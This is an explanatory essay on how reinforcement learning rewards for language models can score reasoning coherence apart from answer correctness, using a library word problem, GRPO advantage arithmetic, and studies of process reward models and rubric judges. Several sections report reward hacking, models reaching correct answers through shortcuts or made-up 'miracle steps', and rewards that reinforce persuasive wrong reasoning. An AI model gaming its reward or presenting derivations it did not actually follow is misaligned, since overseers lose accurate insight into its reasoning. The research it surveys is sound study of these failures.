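# Scoring the coherence of AI reasoning separately from its correctness

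## Coherence, correctness and the rewards built from them

Language models usually reason in writing before they answer a hard question. A grader, often another language model, can score the reasoning separately from the final answer. The two scores can disagree, which matters most in reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model produces many responses, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete response sampled from it is a rollout. Developers have to decide whether to give any reward to a rollout that reasons carefully to a wrong answer. Withholding the reward may waste the good steps in its reasoning, but granting one may train the policy to argue more convincingly for wrong answers.

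A small word problem is enough to pull the marks apart. A library shelf holds 40 books. On Monday readers borrow a quarter of them. On Tuesday readers return 4. On Wednesday a librarian moves half of the books on the shelf to a storeroom. How many books stay on the shelf? The right answer is 17, and four rollouts might go like this:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
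| Step 1 | A quarter of 40 is 10, so readers borrow 10. | A quarter of 40 is 8, so readers borrow 8. | Readers leave a quarter of the books on the shelf. | A quarter of 40 is 10, so readers borrow 10. |
| Step 2 | 40 − 10 = 30 books stay. | 40 − 8 = 30 books stay. | A quarter of 40 is 10, so 10 books stay. | 40 + 4 = 44 books are on the shelf. |
| Step 3 | 30 + 4 = 34 after the returns. | 30 + 4 = 34 after the returns. | 10 + 4 = 14 after the returns. | 44 − 6 = 38 books are left. |
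| Step 4 | Half of 34 is 17. | Half of 34 is 17. | Half of 14 is 7. | Half of 30 is 15. |
| Answer | 17 | 17 | 7 | 15 |

Response A is correct and its reasoning is sound. Response B reaches the correct answer of 17 through two errors that cancel, since it calculates a quarter of 40 as 8 instead of 10, then 40 minus 8 as 30 instead of 32. Response C mistakes the quarter of the books that readers borrowed on Monday for the quarter that remained, but reasons correctly after that. Response D is barely coherent. All four of its sums are right, but it never subtracts the borrowed books, and it uses the numbers 6 and 30 without any basis.

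Right answers that rest on faulty steps, like Response B's, are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a count from ProcessBench, a benchmark of worked solutions with the errors marked. Of the solutions that reached the right answer to an olympiad-level problem, 51.8% contained a faulty step.

### What there is to score

From here on, correctness means only that the final answer is right. Responses A and B are correct, but C and D are not. Step correctness means that what a single step asserts is true of the problem and free of error. No step in response C is correct, since the shelf never holds 10, 14 or 7 books.

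A step is coherent if it follows from the steps before it, even if one of those was false. Response C is coherent from its second step to its last. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang et al., 2025) uses the word in this sense and pairs it with relevance, which is whether a step is grounded in the question and deals with a necessary part of it. C's last two steps are also relevant, because any solution has to add the returned books and halve the total. D's subtraction of 6 is neither coherent nor relevant.

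Other writers divide the criteria differently and use "coherence" in a different sense. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the literature into groundedness (the step agrees with what the question states), validity (the step contains no error, which many authors take to mean that earlier steps entail it), coherence and utility. Their coherence is narrower than the kind defined above, since it requires only that whatever a step needs has already appeared. In their example, a step fails because it adds 42 to 16 when nothing has explained the 42. D's stray 6 fails for the same reason. Do and colleagues use "coherence" to mean something closer to Lee and Hockenmaier's validity, in the sense of entailment by earlier steps.

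A step has utility if it helps to reach the right answer. One way to measure this is the probability of finishing correctly from that point, and by this measure an error can be useful. After B's first step, careful arithmetic leads to 32, then 36, then 18, which is wrong. The second slip, which is the worst subtraction in the table, leads the solution back to the correct answer, 17.

Do and colleagues offer some evidence that real solutions, like invented ones, can have some of these properties without the others. They had mathematics educators label each step of 100 model-written solutions to grade-school problems for relevance and coherence, and compared the labels with existing judgments of validity. Many solutions with an invalid step were still relevant and coherent throughout. These reached the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for solutions that had an invalid step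 and were also irrelevant or incoherent somewhere. The percentages are rough because only about fifty solutions had an invalid step. Some solutions with wrong answers stayed coherent until a late mistake, while others became incoherent early.

### Outcome rewards, process reward models and rubric judges

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. In mathematics, a program compares the answer with a key, and in coding, it runs tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checks need problems with a known answer, and that one mark at the end of a long solution gives little information about the steps inside it. In the library problem, A and B each get 1, and C and D each get 0.

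A process score is any score for the reasoning itself. One source is a process reward model, or PRM, which is a model trained to score each step of a solution given the question and the steps so far. Most PRMs are language models with a small extra layer that outputs a number. The number's meaning depends on the labels used to train the PRM, which developers get in three ways. People can read solutions and mark each step, as they did for PRM800K, a public collection of human step labels. A language model can mark the steps instead. Or a program can label a step without judging its content, by cutting the solution off after that step, having a model finish it several times, and counting how many of these sampled continuations reach the right answer.

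Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared all three in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). To label steps by continuation, they ran eight completions from each step and counted the step as correct if at least one reached the right answer. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error or confirm that there is none. The PRM trained on 264,000 samples with human labels scored 56.5 out of 100. The other two were trained on 860,000 samples each, and scored 46.5 with labels from a model judge and 40.1 with labels from continuations.

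When the task was to pick the best of eight candidate solutions by final answer, the order reversed: 65.9% for continuations, 65.3% for the judge, and 64.9% for human labels. The differences are small, and a plain majority vote among the eight did better than all three, at 66.2%. The reversal still makes sense, because a PRM trained on continuations learns to predict whether a solution will end correctly, which helps in choosing answers but much less in finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a PRM proper, which judges the current step as it stands, from a value model, which estimates future success. They argue that continuation labels introduce the value model's task into PRM training.

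Suppose a program cuts Response C off after "10 + 4 = 14" and a strong model finishes it eight times. If the model corrects the misreading in one run and starts again, the step gets a positive label, although it is false. Otherwise it gets a negative label, although 14 follows from 10 and 4. Neither label involves checking that inference.

Another family of PRMs looks for the first error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. They consider the correctness of individual steps after an error "ill-defined", so they label prefixes (the solution up to a given step) rather than steps. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too. Under this rule, C's first error is at step 1 and D's is at step 2. A grader that rewarded longer error-free prefixes would therefore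 rank the incoherent D above the coherent C.

Jia and colleagues train their detector on final answers rather than step labels, assuming that a chain of reasoning is right exactly when all its steps are. In Response B, the final answer is not a reliable guide to whether the steps are right, and the ProcessBench count suggests that there are many more such cases on hard problems.

PRMs score every step, but they can also end up mainly grading the answer. Zhang and colleagues looked at which step of a solution got the lowest score, because that score largely decides how the solution ranks. For four of the public PRMs they examined, it was the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses, so much of the ranking depended on that step.

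Some PRMs do assess something like coherence. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes PathFinder-PRM, which estimates the probability of different kinds of error in a step before computing a reward. One kind is the consistency error, in which a step conflicts with the question, the earlier steps or an established constraint. This is not quite coherence either, because it would include a misreading like C's. Liu and colleagues also describe PRMs with two outputs, one for the correctness of the step and one for its chance of leading to the right answer. Still, a PRM score alone should not be treated as a coherence score unless the PRM was trained on coherence labels.

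The most direct way to get a coherence score is to ask for one. A rubric judge is a language model that grades a response against a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual reward as a weighted sum,

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight. A rubric for the library problem might give half the weight to "the final answer is 17" and half to "each step uses the result of the step before". Response C would then earn 0.5. That total mixes correctness with coherence, and someone who sees only the total cannot tell C from a response that guessed 17 and explained nothing. The two criterion scores, kept apart, would tell them apart (if the judge can actually score one without being swayed by the other).

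Liu and colleagues warn that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading reward even when the judge's comments read well. They also warn that policies can exploit the omission through reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

### Steps that follow from a mistake

A step like C's "10 + 4 = 14" is the hard case for any process score. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call this an accumulation error, meaning a step that is logically valid but has at least one incorrect premise. They find such errors by linking every step to the earlier ones it depends on, checking it against those premises alone, and then tracing the links back to see whether any premise was wrong. A step that is wrong in itself, through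 a miscalculation or a bad inference, is a native error. By these definitions, C contains one native error and three accumulation errors. This classification gives about as much detail as a grader could want, but language models reading a whole solution at once seldom spot the accumulation errors.

Other labelling schemes treat the same step differently. Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first error from their continuation-labelled training data because they held that the validity of those steps no longer mattered. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) keeps the later steps, because models that write long solutions often go back and correct themselves. It labels a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier error and correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, a step that only restates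 or organises the current state of the reasoning can count as correct even after an error, but a step that uses the error to advance the argument counts as incorrect and is given the same error type.

So a grader may label "14 books after the returns" an accumulation error, a missing data point, or simply wrong, depending on whose labels trained it. Each choice can be reasonable, depending on the grader's purpose. The steps after the first error add little if the goal is to find where a solution broke. But they are most of the evidence for deciding whether the policy should learn from C, and a grader that marks them all false can't score C above a response with incoherent reasoning.

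### From scores to training

A score affects the policy only through an algorithm. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and compares them with one another. The comparison yields an advantage for each rollout, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write it as

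Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around that average: σ = √[(1/G) Σⱼ (Rⱼ − μ)²]. In words, take a rollout's reward, subtract the group average, and divide by the spread. Every token of the rollout then receives the same advantage. If each step earns its own reward, the calculation changes, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the advantage in that case as the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow.

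When the reward is 0 or 1, a group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong has no spread in reward, so it doesn't change the policy. Bay and Yearick calculated from recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would have no spread. A variant called DAPO discards such groups.

Developers can combine the two marks in several ways, and three simple rules cover the main disagreement. Correctness, c, is 0 or 1. Process quality, q, ranges from 0 to 1 and is measured here as the share of a response's four steps that follow from the question and earlier steps. The table gives each response's reward and, in brackets, its advantage when the four responses form one group. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 are only illustrative.

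| Response | c | q | R = c | R = 0.6c + 0.4q | R = c(0.6 + 0.4q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and sound | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 (+1.00) | 1.0 (+1.24) | 1.0 (+1.21) |
| B: right by two errors | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 (+1.00) | 0.8 (+0.69) | 0.8 (+0.77) |
| C: wrong but consistent | 0 | 0.75 | 0.0 (−1.00) | 0.3 (−0.69) | 0.0 (−0.99) |
| D: wrong and disjointed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0 (−1.00) | 0.1 (−1.24) | 0.0 (−0.99) |

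In this mixed group, all the rules reinforce A and B and discourage C and D. Under the additive rule, 0.6c + 0.4q, a wrong answer earns at most 0.4 and a right one at least 0.6, so a well-structured wrong answer cannot outscore a right one in the same group.

That protection disappears when every answer in the group is wrong. If a group has two rollouts like C and two like D, the answer-only rule gives them all zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The additive rule gives each C 0.3 and each D 0.1. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so each C gets an advantage of +1 and each D gets −1. Training then reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as the answer-only rule reinforced A in the mixed group. Reducing the weight on q from 0.4 to 0.01 would leave the advantages at +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops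 the division, would give each C an advantage of only +0.1 at the original weight. The choice of rule matters most on hard problems, because they produce the most groups with no correct answers.

The result also depends on how q is defined. If q were the share of correct steps, with no credit for steps that follow from a mistake, C would score 0 and D would score 0.25. The same rule would then reinforce D, the disjointed response, and discourage C, the consistent one.

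Each rule reflects a view of what training should reward. R = c reflects the view that only the answer should count, so the lucky B earns the same reward as the sound A, and C earns the same as D. Defenders of this rule accept both results because good presentation cannot change the reward.

The rule R = 0.6c + 0.4q reflects the view that sound steps deserve credit whatever the answer. It is the only one of these rules that separates C from D, and the only one that can reinforce persuasive wrongness, meaning wrong answers whose presentation makes a grader or reader more likely to accept them. Whether rewarding C's three good steps is worth that risk depends on what a policy learns from them and how far the grader's q can be trusted.

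R = c(0.6 + 0.4q) reflects the view that the process should earn credit only when the answer is right. Multiplying by c acts as a gate that withholds process reward from wrong answers. This rule ranks A above B, which the answer-only rule cannot do, and it would discourage B in a group made up only of right answers like these. Response C earns nothing, and a group of wrong answers leaves the policy unchanged.

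## The case for grading only the final answer

Supporters of the first rule, R = c, can still value good reasoning. Their case rests mostly on the differences between the graders. Comparing an answer with a key takes almost no compute, and Response C's 7 won't match a key of 17 however polished its reasoning is. A learned judge of reasoning takes more work to build and more compute to run, and it makes mistakes. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including reasoning it scores highly by mistake, so a judge that works well on ordinary solutions may do badly on those the policy learns to write.

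### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on a large scale without grading the content of its reasoning. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward that gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and answer inside the required tags. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

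DeepSeek's researchers give three reasons for dropping process reward models (PRMs) in an appendix on failed attempts. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since models may label steps poorly and human labeling does not scale. Third, a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole process. The researchers grant that PRMs are good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, and that these failures do not prove the approach unworkable. They give no figures for the failed runs, so others have only one laboratory's account and cannot evaluate the experiments themselves.

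The researchers were nearly as wary of learned rewards elsewhere. For general requests with no answer key, they trained R1 using models of human preference, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking. R1-Zero tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so for R1 they added a mild reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

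Parts of the verdict are now dated. A rubric judge that gives one mark to a whole response needs no step boundaries, which removes the first reason and eases the second. The third reason was hacking, which *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes mainly to how algorithms add up a PRM's scores. They usually credit a step with the sum of the rewards from that point on, so a rollout can gain by surrounding a bad step with many well-scored ones. The proposed method, PURE, uses the lowest of those rewards instead, so one bad step limits the credit.

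Cheng, Li and colleagues tried PURE on a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters. Overall accuracy was 49.3% with the PRM as the only reward, 48.3% with answer checks alone, and 53.3% with both. The word "inevitably" was therefore too strong, at least for runs of this size. But the PRM-only policy did eventually start hacking its reward, and mixing in about a tenth of answer checks kept training stable for 500 steps.

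### Step credit from outcomes alone

A single mark for a whole solution can still give different credit to different steps during training. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO does this whenever some rollouts in a group begin in the same way.

The library problem can show how. With responses A to D in one group, the answer-only rule gives every token of A and B an advantage of +1 and every token of C and D −1. But A and D open with the same sentence, and B shares its first five words. Since nothing before those words differs, the policy gives them the same probability in each rollout, and the pushes up and down act on the same quantity. If k rollouts share a stretch of text, and P is the term through which its probability enters the training objective, then

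P·a₁ + P·a₂ + … + P·a_k = k·P·ā

where a₁ to a_k are the rollouts' advantages and ā is their average. Replacing each advantage with ā leaves the total unchanged. This is what would happen if a PRM scored the stretch by the average outcome of the rollouts that contain it.

| Stretch of text | Found in | Average reward | Effective advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A quarter of 40 is" | A, B, D | 0.67 | +0.33 |
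| "10, so readers borrow 10" (and the "40" that follows) | A, D | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| "8, so readers borrow 8" and the rest of B | B | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| The rest of A | A | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| The rest of D | D | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| All of C | C | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The equivalence is exact only under two conditions. The algorithm must average over all the tokens in the group together, as DAPO does, instead of averaging within each rollout first. It must also make only one update per batch of rollouts, so that a safeguard against large updates is never triggered. The result is only interesting if rollouts share openings, because otherwise the hidden PRM is just the outcome reward.

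Sullivan and Koller checked this last point while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With six rollouts per group, 99.8% of 6,700 groups had some shared structure, and with 36 per group, all of them did. A few shared words are enough to count, so we can tell little from these percentages about how much of the reasoning gets its own credit. The proportion of tokens in shared stretches did grow during training, though.

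This hidden PRM scores a step by estimating future success, as do the continuation labels that Zhang and colleagues warned about, rather than by checking the step itself as a teacher would. In the table, B's false "8" gets +1 and the correct "10" gets nothing, because the one rollout that wrote 8 happened to succeed. The estimates are very rough when only two or three rollouts pass through a step, and once a rollout's wording differs from all the others, the rest of it gets a single score. So the proof shows that outcome rewards can tell steps apart, but not that they take into account whether a step is sound.

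The proof also exposed a flaw in GRPO, which gives an opening shared by k rollouts k times the weight. When the best rollout in a group shares its opening with two that fail badly, the three can average a lower reward than the whole group. Training then discourages that opening three times as strongly as it would without that factor. Sullivan and Koller's correction, λ-GRPO, divides by k. It beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models and five benchmarks, without a learned judge. Some of those benchmarks are small and the margins of error are wide, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

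### Reasoning that helps without being valid

Process scoring is based on the assumption that better reasoning is worth rewarding, at least as a way to get better answers. That assumption is hard to test on ordinary prose, because no program can check it line by line. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before each path, the training data included a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing every cell the algorithm opened or closed and the associated costs. A program could then check whether a model's own traces followed the rules of A*.

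Models trained only on correct traces still wrote invalid ones before correct paths. Models trained on traces from unrelated mazes performed about as well as those trained on matching traces, and did better on types of maze that were not in the training data. The researchers continued training with GRPO, rewarding correct solutions. Accuracy rose, but the traces did not consistently become more valid, and in some cases became less valid.

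In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on synthetic word problems. The program that writes these problems records which quantities each answer depends on, so a checker can test each step's inputs as well as its arithmetic. The researchers trained small models only on valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, the models' answers were almost always correct and their traces were almost always valid. With 23 operations, the hardest setting, accuracy fell to 58.0%, and 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, an error a quick reader could easily miss.

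Damaged training data gave more mixed results. Models trained on traces with lightly scrambled words produced no traces that passed the checker, yet they scored 60.1% on the hardest problems, slightly above models trained on clean traces. Heavier scrambling cut the score to 27.8%. Models trained on traces from other problems answered 82% correctly within the trained range, but mostly on short problems, and on longer ones they did little better than a program that always answers zero. This is the opposite of the maze result, so the content of a trace seems to matter on some tasks but not on others.

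Both experiments used tiny models on artificial tasks, and neither rewarded a model for valid steps, so they cannot show that such rewards would be useless. They do show that a right answer is weak evidence of valid reasoning, especially on problems harder than those in training. Puduppully and colleagues also caution that an invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally. For a supporter of answer-only rewards, this is a reason not to grade the trace, since penalizing every invalid step might penalize something that helps.

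Another reason is that rewarding or penalising written reasoning may make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. However, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* that when models were trained to write shorter reasoning, outside influences on the answer usually remained visible in it.

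### Right answers by the wrong route

The same evidence supports the main objection to this position. If a model can reach right answers without valid reasoning, then rewarding only right answers gives it no incentive to reason validly. Response B gets the same score as Response A, and so does a derivation that the model made up to fit an answer it already had.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often solution hacking occurs in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They define it as reaching the correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the step the problem was meant to test. For example, guessing a formula and checking that it fits is a hack if the task was to derive the formula. They don't count unusual but legitimate methods as hacks.

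Experts with doctorates labeled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to calibrate an automatic judge. The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at olympiad level, and 37.4% on HLE, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Across the frontier models tested, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that counted as correct were hacks by this measure. Discounting them can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 was ahead of Kimi-K3 on plain accuracy, 48.1% to 46.9%, but behind on answers that were both correct and free of hacking, 38.0% to 41.7%.

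The rates that Ren and colleagues report are better read as rough estimates than as lower bounds. They call the rates lower bounds because the judge found only 61% of the hacks that the experts had found. But the judge flagged 32.4% of the expert-labelled solutions, against the experts' 35.2%, which implies that about a third of its flags were on solutions the experts had passed.

The definition of a hack is also open to question. In the paper's mathematical example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, searched for primes nearby, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory. Yet a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so six primes with the right product must be the answer, however the model found them. This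 solution avoids the skill the examiner wanted to test, but it isn't incoherent, and a developer who wants a model that solves problems might be glad to reward it.

The researchers also told a model not to take shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. Most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, but the model also produced fewer honest solutions.

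### Miracle steps and a rubric to remove them

Ren and colleagues studied finished models. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their own, using outcome rewards on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Annotators then examined solutions that had correct answers but unsound reasoning, and sorted the faults into six types.

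| Type of fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing three cases and declaring a rule for all numbers | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct answer after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be true | 18 |
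| Outcome irrelevance | Getting x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for its absolute value | 15 |

Response B belongs in the last row, which also includes pairs of errors that cancel out. Miracle steps are more worrying because they may not be luck. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. For problems where it had produced a miracle step, the correct answer was on the list 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other faults. They suspect that the model had memorised answers before this training began and jumped to them when a derivation failed, but they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

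Their remedy is a rubric reward model, which they built in three stages. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each problem. Each scheme had to be fair to any valid method and target the faults in the table, for instance by requiring an explicit link between steps. The researchers dropped problems where Gemini's own answer was wrong. Next, Gemini used the schemes to mark solutions from weaker and stronger models. Finally, the researchers trained another 4-billion-parameter model to predict Gemini's mark from the problem, the scheme and the solution.

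The result was better than an existing process reward model (PRM) at spotting unsound solutions with correct answers. It scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the PRM scored 0.38. But 17.6% of the solutions to which it gave full marks were still unsound.

Mang and colleagues then trained the policy again with the rubric mark in place of the answer check, changing nothing else. They sampled up to 1,024 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem and measured how often at least one had both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The rate was 26.7% for the outcome-trained policy and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one. Counting correct answers regardless of reasoning, the figures work out to 57.9% and 83.9%, so the rubric policy also found correct answers more often. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Harmless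 errors ("outcome irrelevance") rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions that leave more room for mistakes.

Those are large effects, but Gemini was involved in all of them. It wrote the schemes, supplied the marks that trained the reward model, and judged the final solutions. Human checks found that Gemini was a fairly accurate judge and did not favour the rubric-trained policy. But those checks can't show whether the gain came from grading the reasoning or from passing on a much stronger model's knowledge, and Mang and colleagues list this among their limitations.

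### Paying for reasoning that helps

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, offer a repair that stays closer to the answer check. Their system, TraceLift, splits the work between two models. A planner writes the reasoning, and a frozen executor reads it and produces the answer or program. Only the planner learns, from the reward

R = 0.5V + 0.5qu

where V is 1 if the executor's result passes the check and 0 if it fails, q is a learned rubric score for the reasoning between 0 and 1, and u is the uplift, meaning the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it.

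Suppose the executor solves a problem twice in eight tries on its own and six times in eight with the planner's help. The uplift is 0.5. If the rubric score is 0.9 and the result passes, the reward is 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725. Reasoning that makes no difference to the executor's success earns nothing for its quality. If a neat plan built on Response C's misreading cut the executor's success from six in eight to two, the uplift would be −0.5, and the same rubric score of 0.9 would add a penalty of 0.225. The reward therefore penalizes a harmful plan more when it is polished, which is useful because it might otherwise encourage persuasive but wrong reasoning.

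To train the rubric scorer, Han and colleagues paired sound reasoning for each of 6,000 mathematics and coding problems with versions containing planted flaws. Across three model families, training on the full reward raised average scores by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 points on mathematics, compared with training on V alone. Because these scores measure the executor's results, they show that the extra term made the reasoning more useful, but not that it made the reasoning more valid. The method also requires extra executor runs for each piece of reasoning, and it still needs an answer check to compute the uplift.

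### Replies to the objection

A defender of R = c can say that pure luck matters less in training than on a test. A habit of miscalculating quarters will produce wrong answers on most problems, where GRPO will discourage it, even if the errors occasionally cancel. Memorised answers are harder to dismiss because they succeed every time the problem comes up. But a developer can fix that by changing the problems instead of the reward. Ren and colleagues mention benchmarks with answers that are hard to guess and altered problems that defeat brute force. Changing the numbers in an old problem would similarly defeat a memorised answer. These changes would still leave some faults in place, such as an unchecked assumption that nearly always holds.

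Defenders can also point out that the repairs have not yet been tested under the conditions that worried DeepSeek. Mang and colleagues trained for 200 steps against a fixed reward model, and Han and colleagues for 600, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. A judge that works in a short run may still fail in a long one. The rubric method also has trouble when a problem is too hard for the model that writes the rubrics, whereas an answer key works at any difficulty.

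The case for grading only the final answer is weaker for tasks that have no answer key. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) argues that answer-based rewards do not scale easily for this reason. In the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) acknowledge that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For those tasks, they relied on human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

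## The case for crediting sound steps in a wrong solution

An answer-only reward gives no credit for any step in a failed solution. This loses little on easy problems, because the same good steps also appear in rollouts that succeed. On hard problems most rollouts fail, and the failures contain much of what the policy did right. The additive rule, R = 0.6c + 0.4q, gives credit for that work. Research on process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step instead of only on the result, makes a good case for grading steps, but the early experiments gave no credit to anything that came after a mistake.

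### Early experiments with step labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained 70-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems much like the library one. Their paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), reports two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems a model gets wrong. The trace error rate is the share of right answers in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

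| Training | Final-answer errors | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating the model's own solutions that reached the right answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people, then learning from a reward model of the final answer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitating people, then learning from a PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The top two rows show that answer checks alone got almost as many answers right as full human solutions did, with far less labelling, but left more bad reasoning behind those answers. The PRM in the last row did train the policy. At each step the policy proposed 96 continuations, the PRM picked one, and the policy later learned to imitate the finished solutions. (Both models in the lower rows also used their reward model to choose among 96 solutions at test time, which accounts for much of their lead.)

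The PRM did no better than a reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right. The trace error rates are noisy, so the small gap between the two models means little. More surprisingly, the outcome model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where bad steps can more easily lead to good results.

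These figures don't cover sound steps in wrong solutions, because the researchers measured trace errors only where the answer was right. The PRM's labels did cover wrong solutions. Annotators marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. Under this rule, all four steps of Response C are incorrect because the misreading comes first.

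OpenAI then tried step labels on a much larger scale. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a PRM on these labels, starting from GPT-4, and used it to choose among many solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. It chose a right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

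This is good evidence that step labels can produce a better judge, but Lightman and colleagues didn't use their PRM to train a policy. One fixed model wrote all the solutions, and they deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. The PRM's score for a solution was the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct, so one bad step could give the whole solution a low score. That makes a PRM useful for rejecting wrong solutions, which is different from rewarding their good parts.

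PRM800K doesn't settle how to treat later steps either. For about 95% of the labels, labellers were asked to stop at the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues wanted a simple comparison with outcome labels, and stopping there also kept labelling costs down. A labeller would therefore have marked C's opening sentence wrong and left its other three steps unlabelled, whereas Uesato's annotators would have marked them wrong too.

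The collection does show that many correct steps can come before a failure. In the main phase of labelling, only 13.2% of solutions ended correctly, yet 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. The second figure overstates how sound wrong solutions are in general, because the researchers picked ones that their current PRM rated highly, and because labelling stopped before later steps could lower the average. Still, it supports the argument that Lightman and colleagues make about credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps caused a result. When nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains a mistake, a model learns very little from having another attempt marked wrong. It can learn more if the label also gives the location of the mistake, which shows which steps to keep.

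### Follow-through marks in school exams

School examiners face the same choice and give marks for work after a mistake. SQA's *2024 Mathematics Higher* (2024), the marking instructions for a Scottish secondary-school exam, tells examiners to mark all working that follows an error. They may award marks for it only if it stays about as difficult as the working in the official solution.

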